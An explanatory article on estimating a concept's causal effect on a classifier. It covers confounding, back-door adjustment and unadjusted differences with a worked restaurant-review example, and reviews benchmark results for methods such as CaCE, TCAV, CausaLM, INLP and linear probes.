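# Correlated concepts and confounding in estimates of a concept's effect on a classifier

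## What is the effect of a concept on a classifier's prediction?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or pieces of text, into categories by giving each input a score for each category. For example, a classifier f for restaurant reviews might take a review X and return a score f(X) between 0 and 1, which its users treat as the probability that the review is positive. Most current classifiers are neural networks. Anyone with a copy of one can compute f(X) for any review, but the millions of numbers inside the network do little to explain, in ordinary terms, why one review gets 0.8 and another 0.2.

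Concept-based explanation describes a classifier's behavior in terms of concepts. A concept is a human-level property of an input, such as "complains about the service" in a review or "contains a bicycle" in a photograph, rather than a single word or pixel. The same complaint can be worded in many ways, and no single word is essential to it. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) points out that an article with a politician's name deleted would probably still reveal whom it is about. The explainer picks a target concept, T, and asks how much its presence changes the classifier's output.

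A concept's effect is hard to measure because concepts rarely occur alone. Suppose an auditor finds that a classifier of news articles gives low sentiment scores to articles about a certain politician. This would be a worrying political bias if the classifier is reacting to the politician, but not if it is reacting to the harsh adjectives journalists use about that politician. A correlation between the politician and the score is consistent with both possibilities. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, give an example from bird identification: an explanation might cite red plumage for every cardinal even though the crest drives the prediction. They want an explanation to capture what each concept contributes in isolation from the concepts it occurs with, which is a causal quantity.

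### The causal model

The definition most of this literature uses comes from Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. They describe how an input and its score come about in three steps. For reviews, with T for the target concept and Z for some other concept, the steps are:

(T, Z, …) = h(u)

X = g(T, Z, …, e)

score = f(X)

The process h determines which concepts a review will contain. It draws them jointly from a single source of randomness, u, so they can be correlated. For example, a diner who had a rude waiter may well have had cold soup too. Goyal and colleagues treat each concept as present (1) or absent (0) and leave h otherwise unspecified.

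Next, g turns the concepts into a review. The second source of chance, e, is independent of u and covers whatever the concepts don't determine, such as phrasing and length. This setup treats a concept as a cause of the text that expresses it. Goyal and colleagues borrow the reasoning from earlier work on handwritten digits, where a person intends to write a 7, the intention drives the hand, and the hand produces the image. Similarly, a diner who sets out to complain about the waiter writes a complaining review.

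Finally, f maps the review to its score. The explainer has full access to this step, unlike the other two. It can run f on any text, but mostly can't observe how diners write reviews. Concepts affect the score only through the text.

### Intervening and observing

The effect of T on the score is how the score would change if someone changed T. The standard notation for such a change is the do-operator. Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics*, defines it as an edit to the model: replace a variable's usual equation with a constant and keep every other equation. Here do(T = 1) means that h draws all the concepts as usual, someone then overwrites T with 1, and g and f run on the result. Z keeps the value h gave it.

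The concept effect, which Goyal and colleagues abbreviate to CaCE, is the difference between two such averages:

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(T = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(T = 0)]

E stands for the average over all the reviews that the process could generate. Statisticians call the concept effect the average treatment effect, with the concept as the treatment and the classifier's score as the outcome. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) still uses this definition as the basis of a benchmark for explanation methods. Because the effect is an average over a population, a concept can affect the same classifier differently on reviews of hotel restaurants and reviews of food trucks.

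An atomic intervention changes one concept and keeps every other concept fixed. Goyal and colleagues assume that this is possible, but the assumption fails when two concepts exclude each other. For example, a review that never mentions the service can't be edited to complain about the service while still never mentioning it. Toker and colleagues instead let a change in one concept also change the concepts it causes, so they estimate a total effect rather than a direct one.

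An intervention on a review can be pictured as an edit. *CEBaB* (Abraham et al., 2022) started from 2,299 real reviews on the booking site OpenTable and had crowdworkers rewrite them to change one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) while keeping everything else the same. Its toy example is "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", with an overall rating of four stars. The rating rises to five if the edit makes the waiter friendly, and drops to two if it makes the lobster terrible instead. People gave those ratings, but the same procedure applies to a classifier f. The difference between f's outputs on the original and edited versions is the effect of the concept for that one review, and the average difference over many such pairs estimates the concept effect.

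Edited pairs are expensive, and most datasets contain none. What they often do contain is a label on each review for whether it complains about the service, and those labels invite a simpler calculation: sort the reviews into two piles, average the scores in each pile, and subtract. Goyal and colleagues use this as a baseline under the name ConExp, for conditional expectation. A plainer name is the unadjusted difference:

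ConExp = E[f(X) | T = 1] − E[f(X) | T = 0]

The unadjusted difference uses the formula for the concept effect without the do-operators. It compares reviews whose writers complained with reviews whose writers did not, and the two groups may differ in many other ways. Pearl shows that observing and intervening give the same answer if everything else that determines the outcome is independent of T. Correlated concepts violate this condition. In an example from Goyal and colleagues, the presence of cars and the presence of bicycles have a correlation of 0.8 in a set of street photographs, but the classifier has learned to recognise bicycles without relying on cars. Editing out the cars leaves the "bicycle" score virtually unchanged, so the concept effect of cars is about zero. The unadjusted difference would still be large, because most photographs with cars also contain bicycles.

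### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Causal diagrams help identify which other variables bias an estimate of a concept's effect. A diagram has an arrow from each cause to each thing it directly affects, and associations between variables arise through the paths that these arrows form.

A *confounder* is a concept that is associated with the target concept, is not caused by it, and itself affects the output. If the target concept T is a complaint about the service, a complaint about the food is the obvious candidate, because the two tend to appear in the same reviews and food complaints lower the score on their own. Requiring a confounder to affect the output is stricter than the traditional definition in statistics and epidemiology, which required only that a variable precede the treatment and be associated with both the treatment and the outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) explain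 in *On the definition of a confounder* that the traditional definition is too loose, because holding some of the variables that meet it fixed creates bias where there was none.

Confounding arises through a *back-door path*, a non-causal route of association between the target concept and the output that starts with an arrow into the target concept. Suppose a restaurant is short of staff one evening. The shortage causes slow service, which leads to a service complaint. It also causes burnt food, which leads to a food complaint and a lower score. The path goes backwards from the service complaint to the shortage, then forwards through the food complaint and the text to the score. The service complaint causes none of the association along this path. The shortage is the common cause, but the food complaint lies on the path, so comparing only reviews that all contain a food complaint, or all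 lack one, closes the path. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, show that this works even when nobody has recorded the common cause.

A *mediator* is a variable that the target concept affects and that in turn affects the output. For example, a diner who complains about the waiter may then write "we won't be back", and that sentence may lower the score further. Like a confounder, the sentence is associated with the service complaint and affects the score, but it is a result of the complaint rather than a cause of it. The path through a mediator is part of the total effect, which is why the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) does not count mediators as confounders.

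A *collider* is a variable that two others cause. Suppose a booking site forwards a review to the restaurant's manager if it complains about the service or the food. Even if the two complaints were unrelated across all reviews, they would be related among forwarded reviews, because a forwarded review that doesn't complain about the service must complain about the food. Conditioning on a collider, which here means looking only at forwarded reviews, can create an association between its causes, but a collider creates none if it is not conditioned on. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives the classic medical example, in which two independent diseases become negatively correlated among hospital patients when either one is enough for admission.

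### Conditions for a fair comparison

If a food complaint confounds the effect of a service complaint, the natural repair is to compare like with like. Take the reviews that complain about the food and find the difference in average score between those with and without a service complaint. Do the same for the reviews that do not complain about the food. Then average the two differences, weighting each by how common its group is:

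P(Z = 1) · {E[f(X) | T = 1, Z = 1] − E[f(X) | T = 0, Z = 1]} + P(Z = 0) · {E[f(X) | T = 1, Z = 0] − E[f(X) | T = 0, Z = 0]}

The variables held fixed in such a comparison form the *adjustment set*, which here contains only the food complaint. By Pearl's back-door criterion, an adjustment set is valid if its members block every back-door path from the target concept to the output and the target concept affects none of them. In the staff-shortage story, the food complaint meets both conditions, but "we won't be back" would fail the second because the target concept affects it.

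Why the calculation recovers a causal effect is easiest to see with notation from Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, a survey of the field. Let X(1) be the review as it would read with the service complaint and X(0) as it would read without it. Every review has both versions in principle, and a dataset shows only one. Within a group of reviews that share the value z of the food complaint, two steps lead from the unseen to the seen:

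E[f(X(1)) | Z = z] = E[f(X(1)) | T = 1, Z = z] = E[f(X) | T = 1, Z = z]

The left-hand side is the average score the whole group would get if every review contained a complaint about the service. The right-hand side is an average over reviews that actually contain one, which anyone with labels can compute.

The first equality requires *ignorability*: within levels of the adjustment set, whether a review has the target concept is unrelated to what the output would be with or without it. Suppose that service complaints tend to occur with noise complaints, and that noise complaints lower the score. Then among reviews with no food complaint, those that complain about the service would have scored lower even without the service complaint, so ignorability fails unless the adjustment set also includes noise. Randomly assigning who complains about the service would guarantee ignorability without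 any adjustment, but complaints in real reviews are not randomly assigned. Other names for this assumption include "exchangeability" and "no unmeasured confounding". Ignorability does not require T to be unrelated to the score that f actually gives, since the two will be related if T has an effect.

The second equals sign requires what the survey calls consistency, roughly that the concept comes in only one version. If "complains about the service" covers both a slow kitchen and an insulting waiter, and the classifier scores them differently, then the score "with a service complaint" is not well defined.

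The right-hand side must also be defined, which requires *overlap*: every level of the adjustment set must contain inputs with and without the target concept. If every diner who disliked the food also complained about the service, no review would contain only a food complaint, so there would be nothing to compare with the reviews that contain both. This requirement is hard to meet for text. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) describes ignorability and overlap as competing. The analyst has to capture enough of a text's other properties to remove the confounding, but not so much that those properties reveal whether the target concept is present.

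### A classifier with known numbers

An invented classifier makes the two quantities concrete. Let T = 1 if a review complains about the service and Z = 1 if it complains about the food, and let the score for "positive review" depend on nothing else:

f = 0.9 − 0.1T − 0.6Z

Half of all reviews complain about the food. Of those, 80% also complain about the service, so P(T = 1 given Z = 1) = 0.8. Of the reviews with no food complaint, 20% complain about the service, so P(T = 1 given Z = 0) = 0.2.

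| Service complaint (T) | Food complaint (Z) | Share of all reviews | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 40% | 0.9 |
| yes | no | 10% | 0.8 |
| no | yes | 10% | 0.3 |
| yes | yes | 40% | 0.2 |

Overlap holds because reviews with and without a service complaint exist at both levels of Z. Ignorability given Z also holds because only T and Z affect the score. With Z held fixed, a service complaint lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.8 or from 0.3 to 0.2, depending on Z, so the concept effect is −0.10. Under intervention, the average score would be 0.50 if every review complained about the service and 0.60 if none did.

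An analyst who has only the service labels would compare the average prediction for reviews that complain about the service, 0.32, with the average for the rest, 0.78. This unadjusted difference of −0.46 is more than four times the concept effect, and the excess comes entirely from the food complaints that accompany complaints about the service.

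## If the classifier is a fixed function of its input, where does the confounding come from?

A classifier seems immune to confounding because its score depends only on the text of the review, and the same text always gets the same score. Facts about the diner or the restaurant can change the score only by changing the text, which the analyst observes in full. This seems to leave no room for a hidden common cause.

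Goyal and colleagues accept much of this argument. They write that, for a given image, the pixels determine the classifier's output, so nothing is random or confounded.

The argument fails because the treatment is one concept in the review, not the whole review. The score depends only on the text, but reviews with service complaints differ from the rest in other ways too, and some of those differences affect f's score.

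The same problem can arise with a kitchen scale. Suppose someone estimates the weight of a bottle of wine by weighing shopping bags and subtracting the average weight of the bags without wine from the average weight of the bags with it. If people who buy wine also tend to buy cheese, the estimate will be too high, even though the scale is accurate and its reading depends only on what is in the bag.

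In the causal model, the association between the two complaints arises in h, the process that determines what a review will contain, before the classifier f runs. The classifier is the last link in the back-door path from the service complaint to the score, and the path stays open even though f is deterministic.

### How large the bias is

A short derivation gives the exact size of the bias. Write m(t, z) for the average score of reviews with T = t and Z = z. The unadjusted difference is then

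ConExp = Σ_z m(1, z) · P(z | T = 1) − Σ_z m(0, z) · P(z | T = 0)

The next step is to add and subtract Σ_z m(0, z) · P(z | T = 1), a device that the online tutorial *difference in means* applies to treatments in general. If ignorability holds given Z, this quantity is the average score that the reviews with a service complaint would have received without it. Rearranging gives

ConExp = Σ_z [m(1, z) − m(0, z)] · P(z | T = 1) + Σ_z m(0, z) · [P(z | T = 1) − P(z | T = 0)]

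The first sum is an effect of the service complaint, because it compares reviews that match on the food complaint. The second sum is bias. T is 0 throughout, so the service complaint contributes nothing, and the sum measures only the difference in scores caused by food complaints being more common in one pile than in the other.

In the running example, 80% of reviews with a service complaint also complain about the food, compared with 20% of other reviews. A food complaint lowers the score by 0.6, so the bias is −0.6 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.36. Adding the service complaint's effect of −0.10 gives the unadjusted difference of −0.46.

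The first sum averages the effect only over reviews that contain a service complaint. Statisticians call this average the effect on the treated, whereas the concept effect averages over all reviews. The two are equal in the running example because a service complaint lowers the classifier's output by 0.10 whether or not the review contains a food complaint. Suppose instead that a service complaint lowers the output by 0.10 only when there is no food complaint, and otherwise has no effect. Most reviews with a service complaint also contain a food complaint, so the effect on the treated is only −0.02, while the concept effect is −0.05. The unadjusted difference is −0.38, so its error is −0.36 as an estimate of the effect on the treated and −0.33 as an estimate of the concept effect.

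A textbook chapter, *Treatment effects* (2017), gives the general rule, which also uses a mirror-image decomposition. Its first sum averages over the untreated, here the reviews without a service complaint, and its bias uses the scores at T = 1. In the modified example, that bias is −0.30. The bias relative to the whole population is the average of the two biases, weighted by the shares of treated and untreated, which gives −0.33 when each group makes up half. Bias can also hide part of an effect. In the chapter's example, the treatment raises everyone's outcome by 1.0, but the difference in means is only 0.571 because the treated would have done worse than the others without the treatment.

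Bias can also produce an apparent effect where none exists. Take a classifier that ignores service complaints altogether:

f = 0.9 − 0.6Z

Reviews with a service complaint now average 0.42 and the rest average 0.78. The unadjusted difference is −0.36, but deleting every service complaint would not change any score.

Goyal and colleagues produced a case like this with synthetic images of a single bar, either horizontal or vertical and either red or green. They trained a classifier to recognize the orientation from data in which 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical bars were red. Recoloring the bars left the classifier's output unchanged, so the effect of color was 0.00, but the unadjusted difference was 0.21. If the two orientations are equally common, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal, so the formula predicts a difference of 0.20 for a classifier that always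 gets the orientation right and ignores color.

The second sum is zero if food complaints are equally common in both piles or if f doesn't respond to them. The estimate is therefore biased only if the concepts are associated and f responds to the other concept.

With several other concepts, the sum can also be zero by coincidence. Let W = 1 if a review praises the low prices, and let

f = 0.6 − 0.1T − 0.3Z + 0.3W

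Suppose that food complaints and praise for the prices are each 60 percentage points more common in reviews with a service complaint. The food complaints contribute a bias of −0.18 and the praise contributes +0.18. These cancel, so the unadjusted difference happens to be correct, at −0.10. Adjusting only for food complaints would make the estimate worse. It would be +0.08, which has the wrong sign, if food complaints and praise for the prices are unrelated both among reviews with a service complaint and among those without one.

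### Correlation in training and correlation in the audit

Correlated concepts can also affect what a classifier learns in training, and an audit should not correct for that. Suppose that in the training reviews, service complaints came with low ratings only because the food was usually bad as well. The classifier f might still have learned to subtract 0.1 for a service complaint. Deleting the complaint would then raise the score by 0.1, and an audit should report that effect even though the complaints didn't lower the ratings in the training reviews.

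A correlation in the reviews used for the audit changes which other concepts accompany the service complaints, but it does not change f. If the analyst ran the same classifier on reviews where food complaints were equally common in both piles, the unadjusted difference would be −0.10.

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, showed how training data can create a real effect. They pasted dogs into photographs of ten types of scene and trained classifiers to name the scene. In one training set, dogs appeared in every picture of a bamboo forest and nowhere else. Removing the dog from test pictures of bamboo forests lowered accuracy from 97% to 78%. When dogs had appeared in training pictures of at least seven of the ten scene types, removing them lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points, presumably because a dog was then a poor clue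 to the scene.

*CausaLM* (Feder et al.) found a similar pattern in text. It trained classifiers to identify the mood of a sentence, then swapped the names of the people mentioned to change their apparent race. The effect is the absolute change in the predicted probabilities, summed over moods and averaged over sentences. It was 0.014 when the correlation between race and mood in the data was 0.005, and 0.345 when the correlation was 0.242. But a correlation does not always make a classifier rely more on a concept. In a separate experiment on sentiment, the effect of adjectives was 0.397 when their correlation with the label was 0.056, and 0.376 when the correlation was 0.4. It rose to 0.634 at a correlation of 0.76.

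Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) separate the two correlations most cleanly in *ICON decomposition*. They inserted an artificial microscope-lens artifact into photographs of skin. They first varied how often it appeared in the melanoma images used for training, from 0% to 90%, and tested all ten resulting networks on the same images. The more often the artifact had appeared with melanoma in training, the more heavily the networks relied on it.

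They then took the network that had never seen the artifact in training and varied only the audit images, so that the correlation between the artifact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. They scored the artifact with a linear probe, a simple model that predicts a concept from a network's internal activity. The artifact's score rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total importance across all the concepts and diagnoses tested. The network's response to the artifact can't explain this rise, because the network was the same each time. Its true reliance on the artifact need not be exactly zero, though, since a network can respond to something it never saw in training.

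A probe's score has a weakness similar to that of an unadjusted difference, because it is computed for one concept at a time. Rane and colleagues compare the problem to omitted-variable bias, the error in a regression coefficient when the regression leaves out a correlated predictor. Their own method analyzes all the annotated concepts together and gave the artifact less than 1% in the network's last two layers. They caution that the method is still observational and recommend following it up with targeted tests. They ran such a test on a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans, apparently by relying on the person's sex. After they retrained it on data in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

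Audits often use data from the same source as the training data, so a single unadjusted difference can mix a learned effect with bias. When 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical bars were red, the classifier that Goyal and colleagues trained used color. Color's effect was 0.58, but the unadjusted difference was 1.00.

### When the analyst can set the input directly

The objection holds when the analyst intervenes on the input itself. Suppose the restaurant classifier took a form instead of a written review, with one checkbox for a service complaint and one for a food complaint. The analyst could tick the service box, leave the food box alone and run f again. The score would fall by exactly 0.10, however often the two boxes were ticked together on past forms. Goyal and colleagues make this point about most local explanations, which explain a single prediction by identifying, for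 example, the pixels that mattered. The analyst can intervene on a pixel by changing it directly.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) applies the argument to Shapley values, a popular way of dividing the credit for a prediction among the input features. The calculation reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each feature with the average change in the expected output when its value is revealed. This requires a rule for averaging over the features not yet revealed. An observational rule draws their values from cases that share the revealed values. An interventional rule sets the revealed features to their values and draws the others from the whole population, as if the two groups of features were independent.

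In their example, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1, which is 0.5 above average. Under the observational rule, learning that x₂ = 1 reveals that x₁ = 1, so x₂ gets half of the credit, 0.25, even though f does not depend on it. Under the interventional rule, x₂ gets no credit.

So even the inputs of a known, deterministic function can be confounded if the analyst only observes them. What removes the confounding is the ability to set them. Janzing and colleagues make this precise by distinguishing the features of a real object from the numbers that someone feeds into the algorithm. The real features may influence one another in ways nobody understands. The numbers are the only causes of the output, and the analyst can overwrite any of them. If S is the set of features that the analyst sets, then

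E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

where X_rest stands for the other features, drawn together from their usual distribution. Computing the right-hand side requires no knowledge of how the features came to be correlated.

Researchers still disagree about which rule to use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict deaths within five years without giving it people's body mass index. The observational rule still assigned importance to body mass index because it correlates with features the model did use. Chen and colleagues consider this a mistake if the goal is to explain the model, for instance to a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. But they prefer the observational rule for studying the world through a model, as when biologists look for genes that affect the response to a drug. They also acknowledge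 that the interventional rule can produce impossible combinations of features because it sets them separately, and that the model's output for such combinations may mean little.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) raises a different concern, that changing one feature in the real world may change others, so its method counts a feature's total effect, including the part that runs through other features. That is a sensible quantity, but it depends on how features affect each other in the world as well as on the classifier. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the observational and interventional rules agree only when the features are independent. The interventional rule is the appropriate one for the narrower question of what moves a given classifier's output.

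The classifier's inputs are the words of a review, and an analyst can set any of them. A concept such as "complains about the service" is harder to set because it has no input of its own. The analyst has to rewrite the text in a way that changes the complaint and nothing else.

### When a learned model fills in the gaps

Goyal and colleagues note a possible exception for pixels, which they leave for future work. Some methods remove part of an image and fill the hole using a model learned from data, and that model might introduce confounding.

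*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) uses a generative model to fill the removed part of an image with content that is plausible given the rest. The aim was to avoid gray patches and blurs, which produce images unlike those in the classifier's training data. Most of the experiments search for the smallest region that preserves the classifier's score when everything else is filled in.

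Suppose the generative model learned from street photographs in which cars and bicycles usually appear together. If the method keeps only the car, the model may add a bicycle back when it fills in the rest of the image. The classifier then detects a bicycle, and the car looks like good evidence for a bicycle even if the classifier ignores cars. This is the observational rule again, with the car as x₂ and the bicycle as x₁. The classifier's response to each filled-in image is still exact, but the model's training data influenced which images it receives.

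Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, added learned filling to three existing explanation methods. They found that it produced more plausible images and improved all three methods on standard measures of accuracy. However, using learned filling risks bringing the correlations back.

Models that edit whole concepts carry a similar risk. If two concepts are correlated in the data and only one is on the generator's list of named concepts, the generator may learn a blend of both under that name, as *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) describes. An edit meant to add only a service complaint could then also add a food complaint, and the score in the running example would fall from 0.9 to 0.2 instead of to 0.8.

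## How far off are estimates that ignore the other concepts?

In the restaurant example, the unadjusted difference is more than four times the concept effect, but the numbers are invented. To measure how far off the unadjusted estimate is for a trained classifier, researchers need to know the true effect, so they need inputs whose concepts they can change themselves.

### Images with a known effect

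Goyal and colleagues gave the first demonstration, using four sets of images. The first is the set of red and green bars described above. The second consists of handwritten digits in 13 colors, where each digit has its own typical color. For the third, they pasted the same object, at the same size and in the same place, into photographs of bathrooms and showers. They chose two scenes that are easy to confuse because the classifier learned to ignore the object when the scenes looked less alike. The fourth is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the classifier labels each face as a woman or a man and the target concept is blonde hair.

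Goyal and colleagues found the true effect for the bars, digits and scenes by changing the concept in each test image and running the classifier again. They couldn't do that with a photographed face, so their reference for the faces comes from StarGAN, a generative model that can change hair color. If StarGAN's edits also alter something correlated with blonde hair, such as make-up, the reference contains some of the bias it is used to measure.

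They compared the true effect with the unadjusted difference and with a popular score called TCAV. TCAV finds a direction in a network's internal activity that separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it. The score is the share of a class's inputs for which a small step in that direction raises the network's output for the class. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) explains that a score near 0.5 means no consistent effect. Because TCAV measures how often the output would rise, not by how much, its values are not on the same scale as the other two columns.

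| Images and concept | Share of each class with the concept | True effect | Unadjusted difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, red | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, red | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bars, red | 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bars, red | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scenes, pasted object | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Scenes, pasted object | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
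| Scenes, pasted object | 95% / 5% | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Scenes, pasted object | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Faces, blonde hair | 60% / 40% | 0.05 (StarGAN) | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Faces, blonde hair | 99% / 50% | 0.18 (StarGAN) | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Faces, blonde hair | 95% / 5% | 0.47 (StarGAN) | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Faces, blonde hair | 98% / 2% | 0.45 (StarGAN) | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Faces, blonde hair | 99% / 1% | 0.52 (StarGAN) | 0.75 | 1.00 |

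The unadjusted difference is too high in every row. In the first row, which is the case worked out earlier, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars are horizontal, so even a perfect classifier that ignores color has an unadjusted difference of about 0.20.

For the 99% and 1% mix, the same calculation gives 0.98 for a classifier that ignores color, while one that used only color would get 1.00. These values are so close that the measured 1.00 provides very little evidence of how much the classifier relies on color. The true effect is 0.58, so an auditor who relied on the unadjusted difference would be right that this classifier uses color, but would overstate the effect by more than 70%.

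TCAV has the same weakness. In another test, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars were red, and with enough training data the classifier still learned to ignore color. TCAV gave color a score of 1.0, the same as for the classifier on which color had an effect of 0.58.

The digits have more than two colors, so Goyal and colleagues used a different measure: the average absolute change in the ten digit probabilities when the color changes, which can't exceed 0.2. They trained classifiers on seven versions of the data, each with colors that varied more widely around each digit's typical color than in the version before. From the least varied version to the most varied, the true effect fell from 0.094 to 0.058, the unadjusted difference from 0.154 to 0.118, and TCAV from 0.160 to 0.117. Both estimates fell by a smaller proportion than the true effect, so they went from 1.6 to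 1.7 times its size to about twice its size.

The unadjusted difference was too high in all 20 cases across the four sets of images. (The estimates that Goyal and colleagues made with their own generative model were mostly much closer.) But in every case, the design made the concept more common in one class, and a classifier that uses the concept learns to treat it as evidence for that class. The bias therefore has the same sign as the effect and can only exaggerate it.

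### Adjectives, politicians and control concepts

*CausaLM*, by Feder and colleagues, extended these tests to text. Its motivating example is a sentiment classifier for political news, like the one described at the start, but with the roles reversed, so that adjectives are the target concept and the politician is the confounder.

Rewriting the articles seemed too hard at the time, so Feder and colleagues altered the classifier's representation of them. They started from BERT, a language model that turns a text into lists of numbers from which a classifier can work, and trained it further on two additional tasks. One task is to detect adjectives, and the training pushes BERT to make this task fail. The other is to identify the politician, and the training pushes BERT to make it succeed. In simplified form, the training minimizes

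L = L(language) + L(control) − λ · L(target)

where each L is the error on a task and λ sets how hard the training works to erase the target concept. L(language) covers BERT's usual training tasks, which keep the representation useful.

The politician is the *control concept*. Because the adjectives and the politician are correlated, BERT might lose information about both without the control task, and the estimate would then include the politician's effect. Feder and colleagues train one classifier on the original BERT and another on the altered version. Their estimate is the average difference between the two classifiers' outputs on the same texts.

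The politician example is an illustration. In their experiments, Feder and colleagues deleted adjectives from reviews and used the other parts of speech as the control concept. They also changed the apparent gender or race of people in short sentences about moods, using each concept as the control for the other. They used the edited texts to measure the true effect. For gender and race, they also tested INLP (iterative nullspace projection), which erases the target concept from BERT's output without protecting a control concept.

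| Target concept | Correlation with label | True effect | CausaLM | INLP (no control) | Unadjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 0.056 | 0.397 | 0.385 | – | 0.010 |
| Adjectives | 0.400 | 0.376 | 0.351 | – | 0.094 |
| Adjectives | 0.760 | 0.634 | 0.603 | – | 0.126 |
| Gender | 0.001 | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.020 |
| Gender | 0.074 | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.331 | 0.076 |
| Gender | 0.245 | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 | 0.057 |
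| Race | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.080 |
| Race | 0.069 | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.621 | 0.044 |
| Race | 0.242 | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 | 0.190 |

CausaLM's estimates are within 0.04 of the true effect in every row, but for the smallest effect, 0.014, its estimate is still three times too high. INLP's estimates are far too high in every row, and for the smallest effect its estimate is more than 40 times the true value. Feder and colleagues suggest that INLP overshoots because it doesn't preserve the control concepts. That is plausible, but the two methods also erase the target in different ways and use different classifiers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preserving the control concepts. In a separate experiment on the topics of movie reviews, going from one control concept to two barely changed CausaLM's estimates (from 0.207 to 0.190, for example), but there was no known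 true effect to check them against.

The unadjusted difference is too low in seven of the nine rows, the opposite of what happened with the images. Confounding may explain some of this, since it can hide an effect as well as inflate one. But the two columns also measure different things. The true effect here is the average *size* of the change in each text, while the unadjusted difference is the difference between the average outputs, so changes in opposite directions cancel. For example, if replacing a man's name with a woman's raises the probability of "anger" by 0.1 in half of the sentences and lowers it by 0.1 in the other half, the average size of the change is 0.1, but the average probability stays the same.

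In the sentences behind the first gender row, gender and mood were practically unrelated, so mood can hardly have confounded the comparison, yet the unadjusted difference was 0.02 against a true effect of 0.086. The table is good evidence that the unadjusted difference is a poor estimate of CausaLM's quantity, but weaker evidence about how much of the gap is due to confounding.

### Probes that measure more than one concept

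INLP probably overshoots because it can delete part of a correlated concept along with the target concept. It trains a linear probe to detect the target concept and then deletes the direction the probe uses, but the probe may also respond to the correlated concept.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can rely on features of correlated concepts even when the target concept's own features identify it perfectly. Their proof covers probes that maximize the margin, the distance between the probe's boundary and the nearest example.

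Suppose a network represents each review by two numbers. The first is positive if the review complains about the service and negative if it praises it, and its size is the strength of the opinion. The second is 1 if the review complains about the food and −1 if it doesn't. The training data contain four kinds of review: (1, 1), (−1, −1), (3, −1) and (−3, 1).

A probe that uses only the first number identifies every service complaint, with a margin of 1. A probe that adds the two numbers also classifies all four kinds correctly, with a margin of √2, or about 1.41. No other linear probe has a wider margin, so training selects this one. It gives food as much weight as service because the mild opinions lie closest to the boundary, and in them the two complaints occur together.

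Kumar and colleagues then tested how such probes affect an audit. They trained a classifier to detect number words in sentences, made sure that it did not use sentence length, and applied INLP to remove length from its representation. Accuracy should not have changed, because the classifier didn't use length, but it eventually fell to 50%, the level of guessing. It fell faster when length and number words were more strongly correlated. Some auditors treat such a drop as proof that the classifier was using the removed concept, which would have been wrong here. Stopping the removal early didn't help either. When the two labels agreed in 80% of the sentences, the removal had already made the classifier sensitive to length by the step where accuracy began to drop, and changing the length moved the prediction by about 25 percentage points.

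More recent work finds the same problem in larger models. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) found that probes often detect a concept accurately while relying heavily on features that merely predict it. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) measured the size of the problem with almost the same concepts as the running example. Klein trained probes on two language models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, to tell whether a restaurant review is positive or negative about the service. In the training reviews, the opinions about service and food agreed 90% of the time. Klein then ran the probes on pairs of reviews from the CEBaB collection in which a person had rewritten only the opinion about the food.

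A score that measured only service would not move. Among the Qwen probes whose accuracy matched the best one's, the "service" score moved by 54% to 83% of the average gap between reviews that are positive about the service and reviews that are negative about it. For Gemma, the range was 25% to 63%. An auditor who checked only accuracy could not have distinguished these probes.

The correlation in Klein's training data was a little stronger than in the original reviews, where roughly three quarters of the opinions about service come with a matching opinion about the food. At 70% agreement, the most accurate Qwen probes still moved by 15% to 54% of the gap. When Klein made the two opinions unrelated in training, the movement dropped to 2% to 28%. Most of the problem therefore came from the probe's training data, which an auditor can rebalance if the food labels exist. The rest may come from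 the language model, whose internal directions for service and food point partly the same way.

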